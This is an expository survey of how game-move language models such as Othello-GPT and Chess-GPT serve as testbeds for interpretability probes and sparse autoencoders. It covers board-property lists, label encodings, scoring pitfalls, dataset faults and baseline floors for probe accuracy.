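# Using Othello, chess and other world-model networks to test probes and sparse autoencoders

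## What is known and what is unknown in a network trained on game moves

Othello-GPT and the chess networks modelled on it are small language models trained on records of board-game moves instead of prose. Given the moves so far, such a network outputs a probability for each possible continuation. It receives neither the board position nor the rules. Several research groups have nevertheless recovered the positions of the pieces from the numbers that the network computes internally. A short program can work out the true position after any move, so researchers can check the recovered positions exactly. This makes the networks useful for testing the tools of interpretability research, which tries to establish what a neural network computes and how. Two of those tools are the probe, which a researcher trains to detect a property named in advance, and the sparse autoencoder, which splits the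 network's internal numbers into recurring parts without labels.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, first proposed using chess to measure how well a language model tracks a changing situation, because the state of a chess game is known exactly. They judged how well the network tracked the board from its move predictions, without examining its internals. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network they named Othello-GPT on the simpler game of Othello and used probes to look for a representation of the board inside it. Later work suggests that such a representation is not specific to one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.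 Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, assumed that the networks track the board and used the board to grade sparse autoencoders.

### Two games written as strings of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips all of these opposing discs. A player must move if they can flip at least one disc, and otherwise forfeits the turn. Discs never leave their squares. The game ends when neither side can move,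 and the player with more discs of their own colour on the board wins.

Four discs fill the centre at the start. Below are the middle squares in the federation's sample game, where Black opens on C4 and White answers on C3:

```
       start            Black C4           White C3
     C  D  E            C  D  E            C  D  E
3    .  .  .       3    .  .  .       3    W  .  .
4    .  W  B       4    B  B  B       4    B  W  B
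5    .  B  W       5    .  B  W       5    .  B  W
```

Black plays C4, trapping the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4, so D4 turns black. White then plays C3, which traps D4 along the diagonal to E5 and turns it white again. D4 has changed colour twice but does not appear in the transcript of these moves, "C4 C3".

The board is a fair thing to look for inside a network because its full state is generally not a linear function of the moves. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function, since a square is full if someone has played there, but its colour generally is not. The colour depends on which lines later moves closed, and that depends on the colours of other squares at the time.

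Chess games are usually recorded in PGN, where a game might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The number counts the turn, White's move comes first, a capital letter names the piece (N for knight, none for a pawn), and the rest gives the destination square. PGN usually omits the starting square, so a reader has to know the position to know which knight moved. Toshniwal and colleagues instead used UCI, which gives the start and end of every move and writes the same opening as "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". This let them test the network with a prompt that ended partway through a move. They gave it the moves of a game followed by "f1", the square of a white bishop, and checked which destination it ranked highest. A square that the bishop could not reach would suggest that the network had not correctly tracked the bishop or a piece blocking its path.

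### From moves to activations

Li and colleagues treated each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for every square except the four that start full. There is no word for a forfeited turn, so a program replaying the game has to infer it from the board. Each move is one token, the unit of text a language model processes. Othello-GPT starts with random weights, including the vectors that represent the 60 words, so these vectors initially contain no information about which squares are neighbours. At every point in a game, the network assigns a probability to each word, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the move that came next.

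The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorising games cannot explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves under their labelling of the board, and a network trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

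Legal play is indirect evidence about what happens inside, though. The direct evidence lies in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way from the transcript to the prediction. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and in a transformer the central activations form the *residual stream*: one vector for each token position, 512 numbers long in this case, which every layer reads from and adds to. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the step from layer l to layer l+1 as

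x_mid = x_l + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the transcript. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. Because this vector is a running sum, a researcher can trace any linear readout of it back to the components that contributed.

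A *probe* is a separate classifier trained to predict a property of the board from the game network's internal vectors. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on many games, and records the residual stream at some layer. The program that replays the moves supplies the labels. For one Othello square, a linear probe multiplies the 512-number vector by a table of weights with three columns, one for each possible state of the square, and converts the three sums into probabilities. For a chess square, the table has 13 columns, one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece in each colour.

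Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, gives the standard reason for using a linear probe. A linear probe has little capacity of its own, and the board is not a linear function of the moves, so if the probe reads the board accurately, the network must have done the hard part of the computation. A probe with hidden layers might do some of that computation itself. Both kinds of probe detect only the property that their trainer put in the labels, and this limitation matters more for what follows.

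### Sparse autoencoders and the missing answer key

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation vector x, turns it into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and rebuilds x from that list. In the standard version, which Karvonen and colleagues use as their baseline, the two halves are

encoder: f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f(x) + b_d

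ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one *dictionary feature*, or "feature", and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction, a vector of length one. The decoder therefore approximates x as a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. The dictionary has many more features than x has entries. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 features on activation vectors of 512 numbers. The large dictionary reflects the hypothesis that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, provided only a few are active at once.

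Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the error. Ideally, each feature ends up standing for one thing that the network represents. But the formula measures only how accurate and sparse the description is, so a low loss doesn't establish that the features are meaningful or that the network computes with them.

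For a language model there has been no good way to answer it. Nobody has a list of the features that a perfect dictionary for English text would contain, so researchers have judged SAEs by proxies. One is *L0*, the average number of features active on an input, where lower means sparser. Another is *loss recovered*. The researcher runs the network three times: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and with the activation set to zero. Writing H for the prediction loss in each case, the score is

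(H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_original − H_zero)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the untouched network, 6.0 with the activation zeroed, and 2.2 with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Then the SAE has recovered (2.2 − 6.0)/(2.0 − 6.0) = 0.95 of the performance lost by zeroing the activation.

Both numbers are useful, but both can be good even when a dictionary's features make no sense. A reconstruction can preserve the network's predictions whether the dictionary uses one feature for "knight on f3" or spreads the knight over a dozen features that also respond to other things. Researchers therefore also look at the inputs that activate a feature most and judge whether they have something in common, or ask a language model to do so. Karvonen and colleagues describe this kind of manual evaluation as inconsistent and dependent on the judge's expertise.

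An experimenter can create data with known features by picking a set of directions and adding them together in random sparse combinations. An SAE trained on this data is easy to grade because the correct dictionary is known exactly. But no network learned these features. The experimenter built in the assumption being tested, that activations are sparse sums of directions, so a method that succeeds on this data may fail on a real network where the assumption holds only roughly.

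Karvonen and colleagues place board-game networks between manufactured data and natural language. The activations come from a real transformer that learned its own internal code, but researchers can check that code against a catalogue of *board properties*, which are yes-or-no functions of the board such as "my knight is on f3" (the paper calls them board state properties, or BSPs). A program can evaluate each property at every move of every game.

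### The board is known, its encoding is not

However, the program computes the board, which is a variable in the process that generated the transcripts. In the random Othello games, the board and the rules determine which moves can come next, so tracking the board would help a network predict legal moves. This doesn't establish whether the network stores a given square, in what terms, or in which units. Such a network is a *partially known testbed*, meaning that the researcher knows the variables behind its input exactly but has to discover its internal features by experiment.

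Take D4 again, together with E5, which stayed white throughout. Their states can be described by colour, or from the view of the player about to move:

| Position | To move | D4 by colour | D4 by player | E5 by colour | E5 by player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | theirs | white | theirs |
| After Black C4 | White | black | theirs | white | mine |
| After White C3 | Black | white | theirs | white | theirs |

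A disc can be correctly described by its colour or as "mine" or "theirs", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. But the two descriptions change at different moves. D4 changes colour at every move but stays "theirs", while E5 keeps its colour and alternates between "theirs" and "mine".

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty. The probes did badly, and the paper concluded that the network's representation of the board was non-linear. Nanda and colleagues took the same trained network, changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, and found that linear probes could read the board almost perfectly. If the network has a direction for "D4 is mine", that direction means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns, so no single set of linear weights can use it to identify black on every turn. A non-linear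 probe can do so by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is. In hindsight, the *player-relative encoding* is simpler, since the same rule for legal moves then works for both sides. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

The network might instead have no separate unit for D4 in either encoding, which is probably the more troublesome possibility for SAEs. It might have features for whole arrangements, such as one that is active when C4, D4 and E4 are all theirs, and another for a diagonal through D4. A linear probe could still recover D4 by adding up the arrangements that include it. An SAE that found exactly those arrangements would have described the network correctly, but a search through its dictionary for the D4 feature would find nothing. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this in chess, where a feature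 for a common configuration of pieces reliably implies that each of those pieces is in place but misses most of the other positions in which any one of them is in place. They therefore use two scores. Coverage measures how well single features match a property, and board reconstruction pools the evidence of many features.

The network may not always work out the full board before it picks a move. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares first became readable with the layer at which the network's predictions first matched the legal moves. From about move 30, halfway through the game, the predictions sometimes matched first, and this grew more common towards the end. The board reading also became less accurate in the endgame. One explanation they offer is that a crowded board permits shortcuts, because when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, a cruder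 calculation may be enough. If so, when an SAE fails to recover a square late in a game, the network may never have computed that square correctly.

The network can also represent things that are missing from the researcher's list. Nanda and colleagues found, unexpectedly, that Othello-GPT linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Karvonen's chess network learned from games between humans, whose next move depends on the player as well as the position. A linear probe on its activations could separate players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 considerably better than the same probe on an untrained copy. A dictionary trained on that network ought to contain features for playing strength, but it would get no credit for them if it were scored against a list of only pieces and squares.

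## Choosing a network and listing its board properties

Before scoring a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher has to choose a network and list the board properties to look for. The choice of network limits that list, because a network trained on random Othello moves needs little beyond the discs and the rules, while one trained on human chess games can also use pins, castling rights and the players' strength. Smaller decisions about what to count also affect the results, and one of them changes the same SAE's score from 0.01 to 0.52.

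### The available networks

Most of the work uses four networks that take game transcripts as input. Li and colleagues trained the two Othello networks, and Karvonen trained the two chess networks, which others call Chess-GPT.

| Network | Architecture | Training games | Legal play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 8 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | 20 million random | top prediction illegal 0.01% of the time |
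| Othello-GPT, championship version | the same | about 112,000 human | top prediction illegal 5.17% of the time |
| Chess-GPT | 8 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | 16 million human | 99.6% or 99.8% of moves legal |
| Chess-GPT, larger version | 16 layers, 8 heads, width 512 | the same 16 million | 99.8% of moves legal |

Othello-GPT's error rate of 0.01% covers only the network's top choice of move, and small errors add up over a game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) generated 1,000 games by sampling every move from the network's probabilities, and 885 were legal from start to finish.

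The championship-game network is a poor testbed. Even the best non-linear probe that Li and colleagues trained on it misread 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network. Cao and colleagues also cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that the championship-game network can predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. These errors make it hard to tell whether the dictionary or the network is at fault when a square is missing.

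Karvonen suspected that the championship network had seen too few games. He turned to chess because billions of games are available online, and downloaded 16 million of them from the site Lichess. Chess-GPT reads PGN one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters and a limit of 1,023 characters, or about 92 turns. The 8-layer network scored 46% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, and the 16-layer network scored 64%, with a draw counting as half a win. Chess-GPT had not memorised its games, since by the tenth turn every game in a random sample of 100 differed from all the games in the training data.

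The papers report different legal-move rates for the 8-layer chess network. Karvonen's text gives 99.6% for this network and 99.8% for the larger one. Karvonen and colleagues, who use the 8-layer network for their SAEs, give its rate as 99.8%. That figure may come from a separate test in Karvonen's paper, where the 8-layer network made 99.8% legal moves from 5,000 positions. The difference is too small to affect the choice of network.

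Researchers can vary the architecture, as Yuan and Søgaard did with seven models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They can also vary the rules, as Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did in *MetaOthello* by training the Othello-GPT architecture on 20 million games of each of several Othello variants.

Networks trained to win games are a different kind of testbed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its network has 20 blocks with 16,384 activations each. The network receives the board as input, in a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, so finding a knight's square in its activations would be almost no evidence of what it has learned. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore probed for quantities that take some work to compute from the board, such as king safety, and compared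 each probe with one trained directly on the input.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did something similar for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces between two opposite edges. Their AlphaZero agent also took the board (9×9) as input. They probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the "bridge", two pieces that their owner can always connect because the opponent can block only one of the two linking cells. As a control, they rearranged the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board. This kept all the information in the input but destroyed the patterns, so any accuracy the probes still achieved was not evidence of Hex knowledge. Cao and colleagues also list maze-solving transformers, studied by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, among the toy models that researchers have examined for a representation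 of the game's state.

The transcript networks are better for testing whether a tool can find the board, because they have to compute the board from the moves.

### What random play removes and human play adds

In the random Othello games, the best possible prediction of the next move depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Representing a strategy would not improve the network's predictions, so the property list can be short.

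Li and colleagues changed each network's representation of one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of its predicted move fell. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, which fits with experts choosing among legal moves.

Human chess games depend on strategy and on who is playing. When Karvonen started games from boards produced by 20 random moves, the 8-layer network's score against Stockfish fell from 49.6% to 15.7%. His skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as played by low-rated players. One explanation he offers is that the network inferred from the random moves that the players were weak, and so predicted weak moves. If so, its activations depend on how the players reached a position as well as on the position itself, and an SAE has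 to account for both.

Piece positions are also correlated in human games. Every chess game starts from the same arrangement, and players repeat popular openings, so a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 often appear together. A feature that detects only the pawn will therefore score slightly higher as a detector of the knight. Random Othello games also have correlations, because each flip leaves a whole line of discs in one colour, but they shouldn't favour particular openings.

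### Counting the properties

A board property is a function g: {game boards} → {0, 1}. In the basic set that Karvonen and colleagues use, each property is whether a particular kind of piece is on a particular square. Othello has 64 squares and two kinds of disc, giving 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 properties. Chess has six kinds of piece in two colours, giving 8 × 8 × 12 = 768.

Thirty-two of the chess properties can never be true, because no pawn of either colour can stand on the first or last row. No feature can score well on them, so anyone averaging scores across properties has to decide whether to include them.

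"Game board" also has to include facts that the arrangement of the pieces doesn't show, such as whether a player can castle or capture en passant, and whose turn it is. A king and rook on their starting squares may have lost the right to castle by moving away and back, and a player can capture a pawn en passant only immediately after it advances two squares. A program can determine all three facts by replaying the game.

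McGrath and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as any function from the network's input to a number, such as a score for how freely the pieces can move. Restricting properties to yes or no excludes such quantities, but it lets a researcher treat every SAE feature as a classifier and compute its F1 score.

### The strategy list and who wrote it

For chess, Karvonen and colleagues added a second set of properties related to legal moves and strategy. They did not do this for Othello because their Othello network was trained on random play.

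| What the program checks | Properties |
|---|---|
| The player to move is in check; could give check with the next move | 2 |
| The player has a queen; has both bishops; can capture the opponent's queen | 3 |
| The player may still castle at all; on the king's side; on the queen's side | 3 |
| The player has a fork, attacking several major pieces at once; a piece is pinned; an en passant capture is legal | 3 |
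| Two pieces of the same type could move to the same square | 1 |
| The opponent threatens this square | 64 |
| The player can legally move to this square | 64 |

The list has 140 properties, counting the queen as one. The definitions are narrower than a chess player might expect. For example, a pin counts only if moving the piece would expose the king, so a knight pinned to its queen doesn't qualify. Threatened squares and legal destinations make up 128 of the 140 properties. If every property has equal weight, as the published formula implies, a perfect pin detector adds less than 0.01 to a dictionary's score.

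Karvonen, Rager and Brinkmann, three of the paper's authors, selected and implemented the properties. They drew on their own knowledge of chess and on the AlphaZero concepts of McGrath and colleagues, who had taken many concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8 and written another 116. The list was therefore not derived from Chess-GPT's activations, and part of it reflects what Stockfish's programmers thought worth measuring.

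This matters because the list may include properties that the network never computes, which would lower the score of even a perfect dictionary. Linear probes do markedly worse on some of the strategy properties, including forks and pins, than on piece positions, so this is a real possibility. The list may also omit properties that the network does compute, as this one omits playing strength, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice may overlook important features.

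The property about two pieces reaching the same square shows how a list can be fitted to a network. PGN requires an extra character in that case to show which piece moved, so a network that predicts PGN one character at a time needs this information. Human players have little use for it, and AlphaZero doesn't need it for notation because it doesn't write PGN.

### Choices that change the score

The researcher must also decide how to label the pieces. Linear probes recover the board state from these networks far more accurately when pieces are labeled relative to the player about to move, so Karvonen and colleagues label Othello squares as "mine" or "theirs". In chess, they record the network's activations only when White is about to move, so "mine" always means "white".

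Testing only on White's turns can hide how a feature depends on whose turn it is. One of their SAE features was active for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. They suggest that it represents an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, with the board seen from the mover's side. A researcher who looked only at White's turns would take it for an e7 detector and give it a perfect score. With both turns in the data and fixed names for the squares, the same feature would look inconsistent. AlphaZero's input avoids this problem by turning the board around when Black is to move.

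The next choice is which token to read. Every Othello token is a complete move, so any position in the transcript except the first will do. Cao and colleagues found that the residual stream has a length of about 300 at the first position, compared with about 23 everywhere else, and they exclude that position when they measure how activations change from move to move.

In chess, most tokens are unsuitable for reading the board state. At the "f" in "Nf3", the knight's position is unclear, and some characters carry little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore read the network at the period after each turn number. The 13 characters of "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" contain two such points. At the second, both pawn moves are complete and White is to play. Because White is always to play at these points, the score never covers a position with Black to move.

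The choice of layer matters little, provided it is late enough. Karvonen and colleagues train their SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth of the eight layers in both games. Cao and colleagues use the same layer but call it "layer 5" because they count from zero. A linear probe for the Othello board is 99.40% accurate there, and 99.48% and 99.43% accurate after the next two layers. Nanda and colleagues could separate empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first set of attention heads, but the colours of the discs took several more layers to become as clear.

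The best layer to probe depends on the network's depth and on the property. Karvonen found that board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer chess network but did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12 of the 16-layer network, three quarters of the way through each. His skill probe did best at the final layer.

Empty squares can inflate a score. Li and colleagues found that a classifier that always predicts "empty" in Othello is right about 53% of the time. When Karvonen and colleagues reconstruct a board, they assume a piece is absent unless some feature indicates it, so counting empty squares would reward a dictionary whose features never activate. They exclude empty squares, which gives such a dictionary a score of zero.

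But leaving them out can distort the score in the other direction. Cao and colleagues note that the scoring suite starts from three properties for each Othello square (mine, theirs and empty), masks the empty ones, and still divides by all 192. A dictionary with a perfect feature for each of the remaining 128 would therefore get a coverage of only 0.667 (128/192). Cao and colleagues keep this scale so that their numbers stay comparable with earlier ones. A coverage of 0.50 on this scale would be 0.75 if the total were divided by 128, as the definition in the paper would suggest.

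### Pieces that have not moved

Chess pieces on their starting squares have the largest effect. Karvonen and colleagues trained an SAE on the chess network's residual stream after the first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. The SAE's board reconstruction score was 0.01 when they excluded pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 when they included them.

An SAE can get credit for reconstructing much of the board from features that only mark a point in the transcript. At the second period of a PGN transcript, each side has moved once, so 30 of the 32 pieces are still at home. Suppose a feature is active at that point in every transcript and nowhere else. It carries no information about which moves the players made, yet whenever it is active, White's rook is on a1 and Black's king is on e8. In board reconstruction, any feature that predicts a property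 with at least 95% precision counts, so this feature gets credit for most of the starting position. Features for other early points in the transcript also get credit, though a few more pieces have moved by each later point.

Masking the starting squares removes this undeserved credit and barely lowers the score of a tool that recovers the board state. With both starting squares and empty squares left out, the F1 score of a linear probe on the trained network fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. Masking does discard some real information. A player can learn a good deal about the game from a king that is still on e1 at move 30, but a feature that detects it gets no credit. That loss seems acceptable, because without masking, a dictionary with almost no information about the board scores above one half.

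### Faults in the released Othello games

Even with the right properties, averages are misleading if the games are a skewed sample. Karvonen and colleagues released a 45 MB file of 990,623 random Othello games that many experiments can use. Cao and colleagues found that all the moves in this file are legal, but that the collection has several faults.

The file is in alphabetical order and was cut off at the size limit, partway through the games that open with E6, one of Black's four possible first moves. The four moves are mirror images or rotations of each other, so each should begin 25% of random games, but E6 begins only 10.78% of the games in the file. As a result, the average for a single square can differ from that of its mirror image for reasons unrelated to the network.

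The usual loading code shuffles the file only partially. It reads games in order and shuffles them within a buffer of 10,000, so a request for N games draws only from the first N + 10,000. For a small N, this is the first percent or two of an alphabetical list, where neighbouring games share their opening moves. Changing the random seed replaces about 80% of the games, but the new ones come from the same part of the list, so the spread across five seeds doesn't measure how the result would vary across independent samples. Two sets drawn this way can also overlap, which matters when one is used to label the features and the other to test them. Cao and colleagues remove shared games by comparing the full list of moves.

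The transcripts also don't mark forfeited turns, so the same colour sometimes plays twice in a row. After a forfeit, anyone who assumes that Black makes the odd-numbered moves will swap "mine" and "theirs" until another forfeit reverses the error. Nanda and colleagues describe their labels in terms of odd and even moves, which would cause this error if taken literally. Cao and colleagues determine whose turn it is by replaying each game under the rules.

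Every game in the file has exactly 60 moves, so the file contains no games that ended early with squares still empty, though random play sometimes produces such games.

### A checklist

- Name the network together with its training games, and say whether layer numbers start at zero or one.
- Publish the property list, who chose it, and the number that the average divides by. Leave out properties that can never be true.
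- Replay every game to find whose turn it is before labelling anything as mine or theirs.
- In chess, read the period before White's move. In Othello, check the first position separately.
- State whether empty squares and starting squares count, and score a layer-1 dictionary under the same rules. A high score there means that the rules are too generous.
- Count the four Othello openings, and remove any game that appears in both the labelling set and the test set.

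## Scoring probes on the board state

To score a set of probes, a researcher trains one classifier per square on most of the replayed games and measures the share of squares the classifiers get right in the remaining games. This procedure has given accuracies of 75% and 99.6% on the same Othello network, depending on how researchers labelled the discs. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well a classifier could do from the transcript alone.

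### One classifier per square

A linear probe for one Othello square has 512 weights for each of the three possible states, so the full set for 64 squares has 98,304 weights. The probes' accuracy is the share of squares, over all test positions, for which the state they rate most probable is the true one.

Accuracy is measured per square, so a probe with high accuracy can still get many boards wrong. At 99% accuracy, the probe misreads an average of 0.64 squares per position. If errors were independent, about 53% of boards (0.99 to the power 64) would have no mistakes, rising to about 77% at 99.6% accuracy.

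The average score also doesn't show which squares a probe classifies less accurately. Li and colleagues sorted the test squares by how long each had been in its current state. Non-linear probes of moderate size did best on squares that had been in the same state for some time, and worse on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for very long.

The test positions should come from separate games, since neighbouring positions in one game share most of their discs. Nanda and colleagues tested on 1,000 held-out games. Karvonen trained probes on 10,000 chess games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which the network had seen in training. Li and colleagues instead split pairs of activation and label at random, four fifths for training and one fifth for validation, so positions from one game could appear in both sets. This seems to have done little harm, since their best non-linear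 probe reached 98.3% and Nanda and colleagues list 98.7% for the same kind of probe.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The two Othello papers probed the same trained network. The table gives the best accuracy over all layers for each kind of probe.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
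| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | not tried | 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | | 73.3% | 37% |

In 2022, Li and colleagues had only the results in the first two rows and their own control. The linear probe did barely better on the trained network than on an untrained copy. They then tried a probe with one hidden layer, and the error on the trained network fell to 1.7%. On the untrained copy, the new probe still misread at least 25.4% of squares, hardly fewer than the linear probe did, so its success must have depended on something in the trained network and not just on the probe's own ability to work out the board. It was reasonable at the time to conclude that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not linearly.

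Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels. Their linear probe's accuracy exceeded 98% in the middle layers and peaked at 99.6%, slightly above that of the non-linear probe with black and white labels.

The choice of labels matters because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t always has the same sign as their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it.

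After n moves, 60 − n squares are empty, so over the first 59 moves an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. A probe that identified every empty square and picked each disc's colour at random would be right about 73% of the time. The linear black/white probe's 75% is only slightly better, so it was probably detecting which squares were occupied and almost nothing about colour.

Li and colleagues give 52.95% for a classifier that always answers "empty". Their main text lists this as an error rate, but a footnote gives the error as 47%. The same count shows that the footnote has error and accuracy reversed, since the constant guess is right 47% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for an untrained network, which is lower than the constant guess that a properly trained probe ought to match. The 73.3% from Li and colleagues is a more believable baseline.

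Evidence other than probe accuracy also supports the player-relative encoding. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, so these heads alternate between odd and even positions as the game goes on. They also showed that pushing an activation along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves to match the altered board.

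Karvonen applied the method to chess. His best set of probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the 8-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer one, against about 75% for untrained copies of each. He adopted the player-relative labels from Nanda and colleagues by training one group of 64 probes on positions where White moves and a second group on positions where Black moves. But within each group "mine" is always the same colour, so the probes would score the same with the labels "white" and "black". His result is good evidence that the chess networks represent the board linearly once the player to move is fixed, but it doesn't show which of the two encodings they use.

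A low probe score can mean that the network lacks the information, or that the probe's labels don't match how the network encodes it. The 2022 results hinted at the second explanation, because the non-linear probe scored much higher than the linear probe on the same activations, so the information was present in some form. A researcher who finds such a gap should try other labels before concluding that the representation is non-linear. Splitting the data by whose turn it is, as Karvonen did, is an easy way to do this.

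The right score also depends on the labels. Nanda and colleagues probed for the discs that the latest move had flipped. They reported F1 instead of accuracy because few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always predicted "not flipped" would have had high accuracy. The F1 score rose from 0.75 in the earliest layer they list to a peak of 0.97.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe accuracy of 80% would be impressive if nobody could do better than 50% without the network, but worthless if a short summary of the moves already gave 80%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring every probe against two reference points to tell these cases apart.

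The *floor* is the best score available from a restricted set of inputs that the researcher declares in advance. The *ceiling* is the best score available from everything the network received. The *headroom* is the ceiling minus the floor. For a numerical target T, a restricted input O and a full input I, Garg defines the floor as

1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

which is the largest share of the variation in T that any predictor could explain from O. Replacing O with I gives the ceiling. For a target with categories, such as the state of a square, accuracy takes the place of explained variation. The normalised score is then

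U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 1 means that the probe recovered everything the full input adds to the restricted input, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than the restricted input. The score can be negative because a network can discard information that the restricted input keeps.

The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can disappear in two ways. The target may hardly depend on the hidden quantity that the network has to infer, which raises the floor, or the input may hardly reveal that quantity, which lowers the ceiling. In most applications researchers can only estimate the ceiling, but in Othello it is exactly 1 because the moves and the rules completely determine the board, so researchers only have to choose the floor.

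### Three floors for Othello

Garg built three summaries of the moves, each containing the one before. None of them simulates a flip.

| Summary | What it adds | Floor, black/white | U of linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs | U of linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | the move number and which square it is | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Recency | whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
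| Placement | whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The position floor is consistent with an earlier measurement by Nanda and colleagues. Their baseline, which always picks the most common state of each square at each move, was right 61.8% of the time.

The placement summary gives the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. If Black opens with C4 and White answers C3, Black's move turns D4 black. The no-flip board still shows D4 as white, so it has one of the 64 squares wrong. White's reply turns D4 white again, which makes the no-flip board correct. Flips accumulate later in the game, but the placement floor still gets the colour right on about 64% of occupied squares. Computing the flips accounts for the difference between this floor and perfect accuracy.

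Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT with 1,000 random games, taking eight positions from each and splitting by game. The linear probe for black and white was right on 74.5% of squares, and the linear probe for mine and theirs on 98.6%. For the second probe and the placement floor, the normalised score is

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

Garg reports 0.92, using the unrounded floor. For black and white, the rounded floor gives (0.745 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about −0.28, and the unrounded floor gives −0.30.

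So the black/white probe predicts the board less accurately than a record of who played where. Li and colleagues' linear probe on the trained network scores about six points above the 73.3% from their untrained copy, but no higher than a placement floor of 80%. A random-weight baseline can be too easy to beat because an untrained network mixes up the moves it receives, and a probe can recover less from that mixture than from a list of the same moves.

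The −0.30 exaggerates the failure because the best classifier for the placement floor was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is much more flexible than a linear probe. Garg also reports scores with linear floors. The black/white floor then drops to 0.762 and the normalised score becomes −0.07, while the player-relative score stays at 0.93. It is fairer to say that the linear black/white probe is about level with disc placement.

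Garg also gave one linear probe both the placement summary and the activations, and compared it with a probe that had only the summary. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for mine and theirs, but barely changed it for black and white (0.768 to 0.767). So again, a linear probe finds the effect of the flips in the activations only when the labels are mine and theirs.

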